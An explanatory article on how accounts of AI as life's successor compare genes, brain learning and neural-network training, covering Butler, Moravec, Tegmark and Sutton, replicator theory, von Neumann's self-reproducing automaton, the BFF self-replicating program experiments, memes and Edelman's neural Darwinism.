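# Evolutionary analogies between genes, brains and machine learning in accounts of AI as life's successor

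## The claim that AI is the next stage of evolution

A successor account is a story about the history of life in which artificial intelligence (AI) comes after biology. In the usual telling, molecules that copied themselves came first, then animals with brains that could learn, then human culture, which spread what brains had learned. Machines that think, and eventually build other machines, come next. The idea is older than the electronic computer and still has supporters. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a Silicon Valley dinner where, in one guest's paraphrase, the host told a table of AI workers that they were the last generation of humans who would need to think about having children biologically.

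Accounts of AI as life's successor rely on comparisons between how genes change over generations, how a brain learns within a lifetime, and how an AI system is trained on data.

### Genes and natural selection

A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring and that helps specify their traits. Most genes carry the instructions for a protein or part of one. *Gene*, a glossary entry by the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), gives the number of protein-coding genes in humans as about 20,000 and notes that scientists have long argued over the word's exact definition.

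Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection does not depend on DNA, which he knew nothing about. The Open University lists three conditions that together are enough for natural selection: organisms have more young than can survive, they vary, and their young inherit the variations. Minnesota State's *Natural Selection* gives the example of green and brown beetles. Birds eat more of the green ones, and the surviving brown beetles have brown young.

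Suppose a brown beetle leaves on average 1.1 surviving offspring for every one that a green beetle leaves. This ratio is the brown variant's fitness, its expected number of offspring relative to its rivals. If one beetle in a hundred is brown at the start, the ratio of brown to green after n generations is (1/99) × 1.1ⁿ, and brown beetles make up half of the population after about 48 generations. The process involves no foresight. New variants come from mutations, which are changes in the DNA sequence, and from recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes. Both arise regardless of whether they will be useful, which biologists call blind variation.

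### Four schemes of stages

Writers applied Darwin's theory to machines almost at once. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, identifies a July 1860 essay by Darwin's American colleague Asa Gray as possibly the first published comparison. Gray compared variation to an owner fitting a new rudder to an old boat, and selection to people keeping the best sorts of boat for each use while others drop out of service. He acknowledged that the analogy was limited, because the changes would spread as they do in cattle only "if boats could engender".

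Samuel Butler, an Englishman who farmed sheep in New Zealand and later became a novelist, argued that machines were the next kingdom of life. His letter to The Press, *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), claimed that plants had developed out of the mineral world, that animals had followed plants, and that a mechanical kingdom was now following animals. In this scheme, each generation of machines inherits its design from the last. Butler treated the pocket watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and he suggested looking in machines for rudimentary organs, useless parts left over from an ancestor. People both introduce the changes and select among them, since "subservience to the use of man" takes the place of natural selection. Because people want better machines, they keep adding a self-regulating power that Butler expected to do for machines what intellect had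 done for humanity. Until machines acquired reproductive organs, they would need people to feed, mend and breed them, and he supposed that they would treat people about as kindly as people treat horses and dogs.

Butler later moved away from this view. As *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts, he wrote in 1865 that machines were extra limbs of the human body, and in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) humans and machines change together under market pressure. If a plough is a limb, the farmer and the plough evolve as one unit, which gives no reason to expect a successor.

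Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out the best-known modern version in *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an adaptation of the book, starts from the roughly one billion bits in human DNA, which evolution found by blind chance, discarding its failures and copying its few successes. Evolution then produced nervous systems that learn. Moravec calls learning "a faster kind of evolution" because it stores information in changeable connections between cells and does not need a new body for each experiment. Example and language later carried discoveries from one brain to another, foresight let people weigh actions before taking them, and information machinery sped everything up again. In this account, speed drives each step, because every new way of storing and changing information is faster than the one before.

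In Moravec's *Mind Children*, as quoted on organism.earth, the last step comes when machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Culture then passes directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA is "out of a job". Moravec calls this a genetic takeover, in which a new carrier of inheritance displaces an old one.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, sorts living things by how much of themselves they can redesign. In *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, a Scientific American excerpt from his book *Life 3.0* (2017), he defines life as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate, and what it replicates is information. Bacteria are Life 1.0. A bacterium that swims toward sugar follows a rule fixed in its DNA, reversing its flagella when the sugar reading falls, and only mutation and selection over many generations can change the rule. Humans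 are Life 2.0. Their bodies evolved, but they acquire most of their "software" after birth. Tegmark puts human DNA at about a gigabyte and the information in a person's synapses, the connections between brain cells, at about 100 terabytes, a hundred thousand times more. People use language to copy some of that information into other brains, so human knowledge has grown enormously over the past 50,000 years while human DNA has changed little. Life 3.0 would design its hardware as well as its software.

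For Tegmark, each step is an advantage because it makes life more flexible. A girl who learns that she has a peanut allergy stops eating peanuts at once, whereas bacteria need generations to become resistant to a drug. He admits that the boundaries are fuzzy, and scores mice at 1.1 and today's humans, with their pacemakers and artificial knees, at 2.1. His use of the word "design" is a harder problem, because he describes human software as largely designed, yet his examples include walking and recognising friends, which children learn without anyone planning it.

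The most recent of the four schemes comes from Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta. He won the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), he divided the history of the universe into ages of dust, stars, life and designed entities. He calls living things replicators. The word usually means anything that gets copied and whose own nature affects how often it is copied, but Sutton uses it to stress that parents can make new intelligent beings without understanding how intelligence works. In the age of design, each generation passes that understanding to the next, which lets designers alter their products in new ways and at new speeds. Researchers bring about this age by working out what intelligence is, and AI systems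 then design further AI systems. Sutton also gives a separate four-step argument that such a succession is inevitable.

The contrast between copying and design is less sharp than Sutton makes it. Developers choose the structure of today's AI systems and the procedure that trains them, but they do not write the millions or billions of numbers that training produces, and Patel objected in the interview that people do not fully understand these systems. Copying also continues. Sutton himself wondered whether an AI with spare computing power should make copies of itself, send them to learn something and merge the results.

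Biologists use "evolution" to mean change in a population's heritable characteristics over successive generations. Moravec, Tegmark and Sutton each describe the coming stage as an escape from that process. Moravec writes of culture breaking free of its "limiting Darwinian roots", and Tegmark of life free from its "evolutionary shackles". All three treat AI as the next stage in a longer history of which Darwinian evolution was one part, so lessons drawn from genes do not automatically apply to AI. Only Butler describes selection continuing among the machines, and it resembles cattle breeding more than selection in the wild.

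The analogy between biological and machine evolution has limits. *Machine Evolution*, an online essay, finds counterparts in machines for inheritance (a new phone keeps the old one's screen), mutation (a headphone loses its wire) and recombination (a television gains an internet connection). It also notes three differences. People direct the changes in machines. Machines have no sex, so they don't compete for mates, as the peacock's ancestors did in evolving its display. Designs can also be archived outside the machine, so an engineer can revive a forgotten idea, while a gene lost from a population returns only if mutation recreates it.

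### Synapses and weights

A neuron is a nerve cell that sends signals to other cells as electrical pulses. A synapse is the junction where one neuron acts on the next. Its strength determines how much effect a pulse has, and experience changes that strength.

*Babbage Meets Darwin* describes a learning machine that the economist Alfred Marshall imagined in about 1867. Whenever two of its many wheels turned together, the machine joined them with a light band. Each repetition tightened the band, so that turning one wheel later tended to turn the other. Similar changes in an organism's brain are lifetime learning, which its offspring do not inherit genetically, so a pianist's child still has to practise. Marshall's thought experiment included evolution as well as learning, since he supposed that the machine might also build slightly varied copies of itself, and that the copies best at finding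 fuel would stay active longest.

An artificial neural network is a computer program that multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and repeats the process on the results. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the output its trainers want. For a language model, which produces text, the loss in the main phase of training is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

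Gradient descent is the usual method of reducing it. Take a network with a single weight w, which multiplies its input by w. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and w starts at 1. The network outputs 2, and with the squared error as the loss, the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. Calculus gives the slope of the loss at this point, which is −16: a small increase in w lowers the loss about sixteen times as fast as w rises. The training program moves w a little way downhill by the rule

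new w = old w − (step size × slope).

With a step size of 0.05, w becomes 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, the output becomes 3.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. After one more step the loss is about 2.07, and with further steps w approaches 3, where the loss is zero. In a real network the program computes a slope for every weight and changes them all at once, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

The table compares genes, synapses and weights. "Disputed" marks entries on which informed people disagree, or for which the answer depends on which comparison a writer means.

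| | What stores the information | What alters it | What judges the result | How it reaches the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | The sequence of DNA | Mutation and recombination, blind to usefulness | Natural selection, through survival and reproduction | Parents pass copies to their offspring |
| Synapses | The strengths of connections between neurons | Experience. Disputed: how much of this is imitation | Disputed: rewards, errors of prediction, or a kind of selection inside the brain | Not through genes. Disputed: whether teaching and language count as inheritance |
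| Weights | Numbers in a computer file | Gradient descent, on data and goals that people choose | The loss, during training. Disputed: whether the loss or people's later choice among models is the counterpart of natural selection | Disputed: as an exact copy of the file, or only through the designs, code and data that people reuse |

Sutton and Patel disagreed about several of these entries. Patel argued that children learn a great deal by imitation. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting, which takes too many steps for anyone to reason out, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the point about seal hunting but called imitation a small addition to what all animals do, which is to try things and predict what will happen. Moravec and Tegmark cannot treat imitation as a small addition, because culture is the middle stage of both their schemes and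 would not accumulate without copying between brains.

The two men also disagreed about what the loss measures. Patel said that a language model has a goal, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Sutton denied that this was a goal, because predicting tokens does not change anything in the world. In his view, only a reward that follows from an action can show whether the action was right, so a low loss on human text is a poor counterpart to an animal's success.

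A developer can copy a finished file of weights exactly, much as a bacterium copies its DNA. A developer can also start a new model from random numbers, keeping none of the old weights but perhaps reusing the old design and much of the old data.

### Explaining, predicting and justifying

Writers use these analogies for different purposes, and evidence that supports one use doesn't automatically support another. Some want to explain how AI works. *The Universe Learning Itself* (Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues, 2025) describes everything from the Big Bang to machine learning as a chain of dynamical systems (systems whose states change over time according to rules). It treats biological evolution as a flow through a space of possible organisms, and training as a flow across a loss landscape. The paper describes its aim as conceptual and claims no predictive power across all these scales. To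 explain how AI works, such an analogy has to show that the mechanisms match, but terms broad enough to cover galaxies leave out most of the differences between a mutation and a step of gradient descent.

Others want to predict what AI will do. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) used a "loose parallel" with human evolution to forecast the order in which robots would gain abilities. They would have the senses and movement of reptiles after a decade of growth in computing power, and later robots would learn like mammals. He based the dates on estimates of computing power instead, in *After Life*. He estimated that the retina does the work of a billion computer instructions per second, multiplied this by 10,000 to cover the whole brain, and extended a trend in which computing became a thousand times cheaper every twenty years. From this he predicted that personal computers would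 match the brain in about forty years, around 2029.

The order has not held up well. Patel remarked that AI systems can solve difficult mathematical problems, which almost no animal can, yet lack the continual learning that every mammal has. Sutton replied by citing Moravec's paradox, the standard name for such reversals. Moravec had allowed for some of this, since he expected the conventional AI industry to develop reasoning separately and have it ready for his robots by about 2030. But he did not base that part of his forecast on the parallel with evolution.

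The remaining use of these analogies is to justify AI's taking humanity's place. Sutton, in *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk he gave in February 2026, suggests seeing AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach, "in which case it should be embraced". *Experience beats knowledge*, a National University of Singapore report on another of his talks, reports that he called the outcome an "unalloyed good". The conclusion that AI should be embraced needs a further premise about what is worth having, because something can be inevitable without being welcome.

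Butler's letter is the clearest evidence that people can expect machines to succeed humanity without welcoming the prospect. He too predicted successors that would surpass humanity in power and self-control, but he recommended destroying every machine immediately. Sutton conceded something similar when he told Patel that it feels to him like a choice whether people regard AI systems as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by.

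## Replicators: genes, ideas and copied software

Accounts of AI as life's successor begin with copying, so whether AI belongs in the same series as life depends partly on whether anything in an AI system is a replicator in the way a gene is.

Richard Dawkins, a zoologist at Oxford, introduced the word "replicator" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) because he wanted a more general term than "gene". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) gives his 1982 definition, "anything in the universe of which copies are made". This is broad, so Dawkins also distinguished active replicators, whose nature affects how likely they are to be copied. The gene behind a beetle's brown colour is active, because brown beetles escape birds and leave more copies of it. A tax form is hardly active, since an office would photocopy whatever form the authorities issued. Natural selection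 can act only on active replicators, and "replicator" alone usually means an active one.

Dawkins gave replicators three basic properties: longevity, fecundity and copying fidelity. Longevity is how long a sequence lasts through its line of copies, since a DNA molecule loses half its original material each time it replicates. Fecundity is the rate at which copies appear. Fidelity is how closely they match the original, and small differences in it add up over the generations. If each letter in a 1,000-letter message has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing at each copying, about 37 per cent of first copies are perfect, but after ten rounds only about one line of descent in 22,000 still carries the original text. If the chance is one in a million, 99 per cent of lines still carry it after ten rounds. The biologist George Williams, whose 1966 book inspired much of Dawkins's, had judged fidelity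 relative to the strength of selection. He counted hereditary information as an evolutionary gene if selection for or against it was several times stronger than its rate of change.

A vehicle is the body or system that interacts with the environment and whose success determines which replicators multiply. A beetle is a vehicle for its genes because birds eat the beetle rather than selecting individual genes. Dawkins denied that organisms are replicators, because sexual reproduction breaks up each combination of genes after one generation and offspring don't inherit changes such as a lost leg. The philosopher David Hull preferred the word "interactor", because "vehicle" suggests a passive machine that carries genes. In an AI product, the natural candidates are the weights file for the replicator and the running system that people use and pay for as the vehicle.

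Some critics thought the word "replicator" overstated what genes do. The geneticist Richard Lewontin pointed out that genes cannot make themselves and that a complex machinery of proteins makes them, using existing genes as models. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, accepted this and suggested that "replicatee" would often be the better word. He kept the concept by defining what counts as a replicate. Y is a replicate of X if Y resembles X in the relevant respects and X was causally involved in producing Y in a way responsible for the resemblance. A photocopy is therefore a replicate of the original page, although the photocopier does the copying. A child's thumb is not a replicate of a parent's thumb, because the parent's thumb has almost no role in shaping it. Copied computer files can also be replicates, since the definition doesn't require the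 original to copy itself.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann described what a machine would need to reproduce itself. His machine carries a written description of itself and has two devices for using it. One is a universal constructor, which can read any description and build the machine described. The offspring also needs a description, but a description that contained a full copy of itself would have to contain another inside that one, and so on without end. Von Neumann therefore added a copier, which duplicates the description symbol by symbol without interpreting it.

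Suppose A is the constructor, B is the copier, C is a control unit that runs them in order, and φ(X) is the description of a machine X. The parent consists of A + B + C and φ(A + B + C). First, the constructor reads the description and builds a new A + B + C, which has no description yet. Then the copier duplicates φ(A + B + C), and the control unit attaches the duplicate to the new machine. The offspring now matches the parent and can repeat the process.

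The machine thus uses its description twice, as instructions to follow and as a text to copy. This also makes evolution possible. Suppose the parent carries a further device, D. A change in the part of the description that covers D produces offspring with an altered D, and the change is copied into every later generation. Damage to D itself is not passed on. In living cells, too, some machinery reads DNA to build proteins and other machinery copies it. Von Neumann worked out this scheme before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953.

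He also designed a version on a grid of cells, each in one of 29 states and changing according to the states of its neighbours. The first full implementation, which used 32 states, appeared only in 1995. Its body took up 6,329 cells and its description 145,315, and it needed about 63 billion steps to make one copy. These machines are so fragile that most random changes destroy them. The design shows that a machine can in principle evolve, but it has produced very little evolution.

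A trained AI model fits half of von Neumann's scheme. A computer uses the weights file both as numbers to calculate with and as bytes to copy, and the copying does not depend on what the numbers do. But the file describes only the model, not the processors, data centres or power stations needed to run it, so the model depends on machinery that it does not reproduce, much as a virus depends on a cell.

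### Self-copying programs from random code

Von Neumann designed his replicator by hand, as did most of those who followed him. Christopher Langton devised a far simpler self-copying loop in 1984. Thomas Ray wrote a self-copying program and released it into a virtual computer called Tierra, where its mutated descendants competed for memory and processor time. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that parasites and symbiotic programs appeared among them. The survey also describes John Koza's finding that random search can find self-replicating programs in Lisp. Langton and Ray each started with a working replicator, so their work could not show how one might arise.

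Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) began the main experiment in *Computational Life* with what they called a primordial soup of 131,072 (2¹⁷) programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. In their programming language, BFF, ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and nearly all the others do nothing. The instructions move two pointers along the string, add one to a byte or subtract one from it, repeat a stretch of code, and copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's.

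In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair into one string of 128 bytes, and runs it. The string also serves as the program's memory, so a running program can overwrite itself and its partner. The computer then cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the soup. It never scores or removes programs. When a self-replicator meets another program, it overwrites that program with a copy of itself, and the copies can then spread through the soup very quickly.

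The team could not recognise a self-replicator directly, so they looked for its effect on the soup as a whole. They measured how varied the individual bytes were and subtracted a measure of how hard the whole soup was to compress. For random noise, the difference is close to zero. When thousands of programs are copies of one another, the bytes can still be varied while the soup compresses well, so the difference rises sharply.

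In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-replicators took over within 16,000 epochs. To check whether they were present from the start, the team stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 epochs and found only three takeovers. When they planted one hand-written replicator, it took over within 128 epochs in 22 per cent of runs, so many replicators are lost before they spread. A lone replicator has an even chance of being in the right-hand half of the joined string, where the left-hand program may destroy it. Switching off random mutation made little difference. With no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings, the share of runs with a takeover rose to about half. The team concluded that self-replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

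The result depends heavily on the language. In a variant of Forth where a single instruction can copy itself into the neighbouring program, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In a simulation of the Z80, a real 8-bit processor, replicators that used the chip's faster block-copying instructions eventually displaced the ones that had spread first. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, no replicator appeared, even after billions of executions. The shortest one the team could write by hand was 60 bytes long. They altered the language to allow a 25-byte replicator, but still none arose. A random 25-byte string matches a particular sequence about once in 10⁶⁰ tries. Planted replicators spread readily in both versions, so the difficulty was getting the first one to arise.

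Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher and the paper's first author, builds a wider theory on the experiment in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He argues that life was computational from the beginning, as von Neumann's automaton suggests, and that it grew more complex through symbiosis, as replicators joined into larger wholes. He extends this process to people and AI.

In *BFF* (July 2026), Knierim, Versari and colleagues, including Agüera y Arcas, revised the interpretation of the experiment. They had built a detector that runs a single program beside random noise, runs the result beside fresh noise, repeats this five times in each of nine separate chains, and counts how many of the 64 bytes survive. A program that scores 48 or more counts as a self-replicator. This let the team time a replicator's first appearance separately from its takeover.

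Using a version of BFF with a single copying instruction, they found that the first replicator appeared in the soup after about 5 million programs on average. Drawing programs at random, with every byte value equally likely, took about 29 million. Random drawing became much faster when the team changed the mix of bytes. It took 1.7 million programs when bytes were drawn in the proportions that the soup itself writes shortly before a takeover, and 450,000 when a coin flip decided whether each byte would be an instruction or filler. Adding the value 64 to the instructions, which helps the two pointers to start exactly one program apart, reduced the number to 94,000. Slow mutation with this last mix was also faster than the soup, producing the first replicator after about 1.9 million programs when one byte in 200 changed at each step.

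These figures show that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful way to find a replicator. They do not show that pure chance beats interaction, because people who knew the language chose the fastest mixes. At the same mutation rate with every byte value equally likely, the search took 950 million programs. The team also cancelled interactions that joined stretches of code beyond a set level of complexity, and self-replicators still appeared but no longer took over the soup. Joining pieces of code therefore helps replicators spread in BFF but is not required for them to first appear. Knierim and colleagues now say that program interaction in BFF is not an effective model of recombination or of the transfer of genes between species. That weakens BFF as evidence for the part of Agüera y Arcas's theory in which replicators become complex by joining together.

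Drawing BFF programs uniformly at random finds a replicator about once in 29 million tries, so replicators are roughly as rare as strings with three particular bytes in three particular places. That is common by the standards of random search, because the language's designers supplied an instruction for copying. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that they also supplied a fixed interpreter, which runs every program by the same rules and never evolves. The experiment supports the claim that replicators can arise without a designer where copying is easy. It has little bearing on today's AI models, which are produced by training and do not need to copy themselves.

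### Genetic takeover, memes and a third replicator

Moravec took the term "genetic takeover" from Graham Cairns-Smith, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, who proposed in the 1960s that the first genes were crystals of clay. A growing crystal can repeat its irregularities in each new layer, and when it breaks, the pieces carry the pattern elsewhere. In Cairns-Smith's hypothesis, organic molecules that formed around some crystals helped them spread. Eventually one kind of molecule, an ancestor of today's nucleic acids, could carry hereditary information itself well enough to make the clay unnecessary.

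Moravec modelled his forecast about DNA and machines on Cairns-Smith's clay hypothesis, in which a new carrier first helps the old one and then replaces it. The precedent is weak because nobody has confirmed that the clay stage happened. The analogy is also imperfect, since in Cairns-Smith's account clay and organic molecules belonged to the same organisms, whose descendants carried on after the clay had gone, whereas Moravec's new carrier moves to different bodies that do not descend from the old ones.

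Moravec's takeover also requires culture to carry hereditary information as genes do. Dawkins had proposed a similar idea in *The Selfish Gene*, where he coined "meme" for a unit of cultural transmission or imitation, such as a tune or a catchphrase. He admitted that the analogy was weak on copying fidelity, since memes seem to change much more often than genes. He also saw nothing in culture that corresponds to chromosomes, or to the rival versions of a gene that compete for the same place on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds to this second objection that life evolved without paired chromosomes for at least half its history. But it also says that researchers have largely abandoned the memetic approach and moved some of its insights into other theories, notably one that treats genes and culture as two interacting systems of inheritance.

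The psychologist Susan Blackmore extended the idea by adding a third replicator to genes and memes. She argues that it appears when machines copy, vary and select digital information without people doing any of the three. It is debatable whether this would be a new replicator or just memes in a new medium. Dawkins defined memes by their passage from brain to brain, but books, recordings and computers can carry the same message, and a song stored on a phone is still the same song. Blackmore's distinction depends on whether people or machines do the copying and selecting, so looking for her third replicator means examining how software spreads.

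In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), which takes its title from Butler's letter, the historian George Dyson told the story of Nils Aall Barricelli, a mathematician who in 1953 used the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to study numbers that copied themselves from one memory location to another. Dyson saw ordinary software similarly, as strings of code that multiply, with people's help, in machines made for copying. This fits how programs spread, but people deliberately write most of the changes in them, so it does not meet Blackmore's requirement that machines produce the variation.

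### Copied or rebuilt

The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that most ideas are not copied. He argued that a copy must not only be caused by the original but also get from it the information that makes the two alike. One person's laughter can set off another's, but the second person does not get the form of the laugh from the first. Similarly, if someone telling "Little Red Riding Hood" has the hunter rescue the girl from the wolf's belly but forgets the grandmother, listeners are likely to put her back when they retell it. Their version then resembles the standard story more than the one they heard. Sperber concluded that people use hints and prior knowledge to rebuild the ideas they receive, and that stable ideas are those on which many minds converge, which he called attractors.

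Godfrey-Smith raises a similar doubt with an example from genetics. He imagines an organism that uses its DNA to make proteins, destroys the DNA, and at the end of its life makes new DNA from the proteins. A single hereditary variant would then alternate between DNA and protein. One could still call each form a replicator, but counting them separately would count the same variant twice. With more changes of form, and more points at which outside causes could alter the result, there would no longer be an answer to which object is the replicator. Culture often involves such changes of form. For example, a song that a bird learns from a neighbour passes from sound to a state of the bird's brain. Godfrey-Smith accepts that some cultural replicators exist, but suspects that they may be rare, or confined to unimportant cases that involve photocopiers.

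If he is right, memes are a poor foundation for a theory of culture. But culture can still evolve by selection, as Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich, whose account of seal hunting Patel had cited against Sutton, argued in 2002. If minds pull every idea strongly towards one of a few attractors, ideas end up in a few distinct types, and some types can spread at the expense of others because of whom learners choose to learn from. Where learning is merely inaccurate, a population can still correct errors that individuals make. If 80 per cent of arrow-makers use the best design, a novice who watches three of them and copies the majority will get the best design about 90 per cent of the time.

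Selection can also work on traits that nobody reproduces exactly. It needs only heritability, which in the simplest case is the slope of a line relating the offspring's trait to the parent's. Imagine that arrows in a village average 60 centimetres and that apprentices choose makers whose arrows average 70. If an apprentice's arrows keep on average half of the master's departure from the village norm, the new average is

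60 + 0.5 × (70 − 60) = 65 centimetres.

The average still shifts even if no arrow exactly matches the one it was copied from. Exact replication is the special case in which the slope is 1. Godfrey-Smith states the requirement more loosely, saying that offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the population.

For successor accounts, this makes replicators less important than Dawkins supposed. An AI system could fail every test for a replicator and still take part in evolution by selection. Even if it passed, selection would also require variation and differences in success.

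### Four ways of copying software

Developers pass AI systems on in several ways, and the replicator concept fits some better than others. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. An architecture is a network's layout, which sets how many layers of calculation it has and how they connect.

| Case | What passes to the copy | Who copies it | Does its own nature affect how often? |
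|---|---|---|---|
| A weights file on 10,000 servers | Every byte | Deployment software, under a company's instructions | Yes, through demand for the model, along with its price and marketing |
| A fine-tuned variant | All the weights, which further training then alters | Anyone with access to the weights and the means to train | Yes, if the model is a good base for other uses, along with the terms of its licence |
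| A student model trained on another's outputs | Part of the behaviour, but no weights | The student's developer, with or without the owner's consent | Yes, because developers prefer capable or cheap teachers |
| An architecture rebuilt from a paper | A design | Engineers who read the paper and write new code | Yes, because engineers prefer designs that train well on the chips they have |

The weights file on the servers easily passes Godfrey-Smith's test, and it is copied far more accurately than DNA. Its fitness is harder to determine. Dawkins distinguished germ-line replicators, which can have descendants without limit, from copies that die with the body that carries them, such as the genes in a liver cell. Most of the 10,000 files are like the liver-cell genes, because the company can build its next model from a stored master file and ignore the copies used to serve customers. The model's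 fitness is 10,000 if one counts copies, but perhaps one or zero if one counts later models descended from it. Because the copies are identical, selection cannot favor one over another and can act only between this file and a rival company's.

Whether a fine-tuned variant counts as a replicate of the original model depends on which kinds of resemblance are relevant. If training shifts every weight by a tenth of one per cent, parent and variant may not have a single number in common, yet they can give similar answers to most questions. The original causes that similarity, so the variant is a replicate of the model's behaviour even where it is a poor copy of its bytes. The changes can also be inherited, unlike a beetle's loss of a leg, because a second round of fine-tuning can start from the altered weights.

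Student models are closer to Sperber's laughter. A student that starts from random weights has to find its own way of producing the teacher's answers, and it may end up with quite different weights. It may also resemble the teacher because both learned from much the same public text. One could separate these causes by training a second student on the same data without the teacher's outputs. Only the first student's extra resemblance to the teacher would count as copied. If a student learns from several teachers, none of them is responsible for its overall likeness. Godfrey-Smith gives the same reason for denying that a child is a replicate of either parent. Selection could still act on student models if they resembled their teachers more than they resembled other models.

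Rebuilding an architecture from a paper involves two kinds of copying. Computers duplicate the paper exactly, while engineers, like von Neumann's constructor, turn its description into a working program. Papers leave out details, and engineers fill the gaps from experience, much as listeners restore the grandmother. The resulting code may share no line with the original, yet a design can outlast any file of weights. Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, in 2017, and developers still build on it long after the models that first used it went out of service. Cells copy a gene's sequence faithfully and that same sequence lasts, whereas in AI the weights are copied faithfully but much of the longevity belongs to designs that people rebuild.

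## Is learning in the brain a form of natural selection?

Moravec extends his scheme from genes to brains by calling learning "a faster kind of evolution". The phrase can mean simply that both processes produce improvements, but read literally it means that some items in the brain vary, experience selects among them, and the successful ones leave descendants. Psychologists and neuroscientists have been drawn to the literal version since William James in 1890, and they still disagree about how much of it is true.

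### Trial and error

The American psychologist Donald Campbell gave the comparison its most general form in 1960. He held that every gain in knowledge requires a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve the ones selected. He called this blind variation and selective retention. A blind trial, in his sense, is no more likely to occur when it would succeed than when it would fail, and it makes no use of the direction in which the last trial went wrong. It need not be random. A ship's radar sweeps the horizon in a regular order, but the sweep is blind because the beam points in each direction whether or not another ship is there.

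People do not search blindly for solutions. A mechanic fixing a dead engine checks likely causes first, such as the battery. Campbell replied that such shortcuts are themselves knowledge gained through earlier blind trial and error. That may explain where the mechanic's good guesses come from, but the mechanic is still using knowledge, rather than chance, to choose what to check.

B. F. Skinner, a behaviourist at Harvard, studied trial and error in the laboratory. A hungry rat wanders about its cage until it happens to press a lever. Food drops, and the rat presses more often from then on. Skinner called this operant conditioning, and in *Selection by Consequences* (1981) he argued that it works by the same kind of cause as natural selection, a kind found "only in living things, or in machines made by living things". When another journal reprinted the article, Skinner (1984) summarised the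 three levels at which he saw this cause operating. At the level of the species, the consequence that matters is reproduction. For an individual's behaviour it is reinforcement, such as the rat's food. For a culture it is the effect of a practice on the group, whether or not the practice rewards each member. He added that a species that learns quickly has less need of inborn behaviour, so conditioning can take over work that natural selection used to do. (Learning can also steer later genetic change, which biologists call the Baldwin effect.)

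Skinner's parallel works well for selection but is vague about inheritance. The food that follows a rat's first lever press makes a second press more likely, but the form of the movement comes from circuits that existed before either press. Whether the second press is a copy of the first or just another product of the same brain depends on what happens inside the rat, which Skinner's theory left out.

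*Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's ladder of four kinds of creature, which differ in how they can adapt. Darwinian creatures adapt only by natural selection. Those born with a tendency to walk on thin pond ice drown, and the tendency becomes rarer in the next generation. Skinnerian creatures can also be conditioned, so one that gets soaked walking on the ice avoids it afterwards. Popperian creatures can test actions in an inner model of the world, so one can picture the ice cracking and stay on the bank. Gregorian creatures have language and can model one another, so one can learn of the danger from a warning sign.

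Dennett called the ladder a tower of generate and test, and it closely resembles the stages in Moravec's and Tegmark's accounts. But successive steps discard different things: first animals, then responses, then ideas. The guesses also improve, since a creature with a good model of ice rarely considers walking on it. Barron and colleagues also object that such ladders tend to emphasize the changes that strike humans as important. They prefer to define the steps by changes in how information flows through nervous systems.

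### Edelman's neural Darwinism

Gerald Edelman looked for selection in brain tissue itself. He was an immunologist before he was a neuroscientist, and *Brains, computation, and selection* (Patton and Parisi, 1989), a sceptical review of his 1987 book *Neural Darwinism*, traces his theory to that earlier career. In 1940 the chemist Linus Pauling had proposed that the body makes one kind of antibody and moulds it around each invader. Edelman, who won a Nobel Prize in 1972 for his work on antibody structure, helped to show that this was wrong. The body makes an enormous variety of antibodies, and the invader selects those that happen to fit. Immunologists called Pauling's type of theory instruction and the other type selection. Edelman thought most theories of the brain were still theories of instruction, because they treated the world as a source of ready-made information that the brain reads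 in. In a passage from his book quoted in *Determination through Universals* (2013), he preferred to see the brain as "more akin in its workings to evolution than to computation".

Edelman (1993) sets out the theory's three parts in order in *Neural Darwinism*, a review article with the same title as the book. The first part describes how the brain's wiring forms, starting before birth. Genes do not specify every connection. Cells divide, migrate, stick to one another, put out fibres and withdraw them, and many die, so the fine wiring differs even between closely related animals. This leaves each brain region with a large stock of neuronal groups, clusters of hundreds to thousands of tightly connected cells. Edelman called this stock a primary repertoire. Several differently wired groups in it can respond to the same input, some better than others.

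As the animal behaves, experience strengthens the synapses in some groups of neurons and weakens those in others, mostly without any major change in anatomy. The favoured groups form a secondary repertoire and are more likely to respond when a similar signal arrives. As evidence that such changes continue in adults, Edelman cited monkeys whose brains reorganised their map of the hand after the animals lost a finger.

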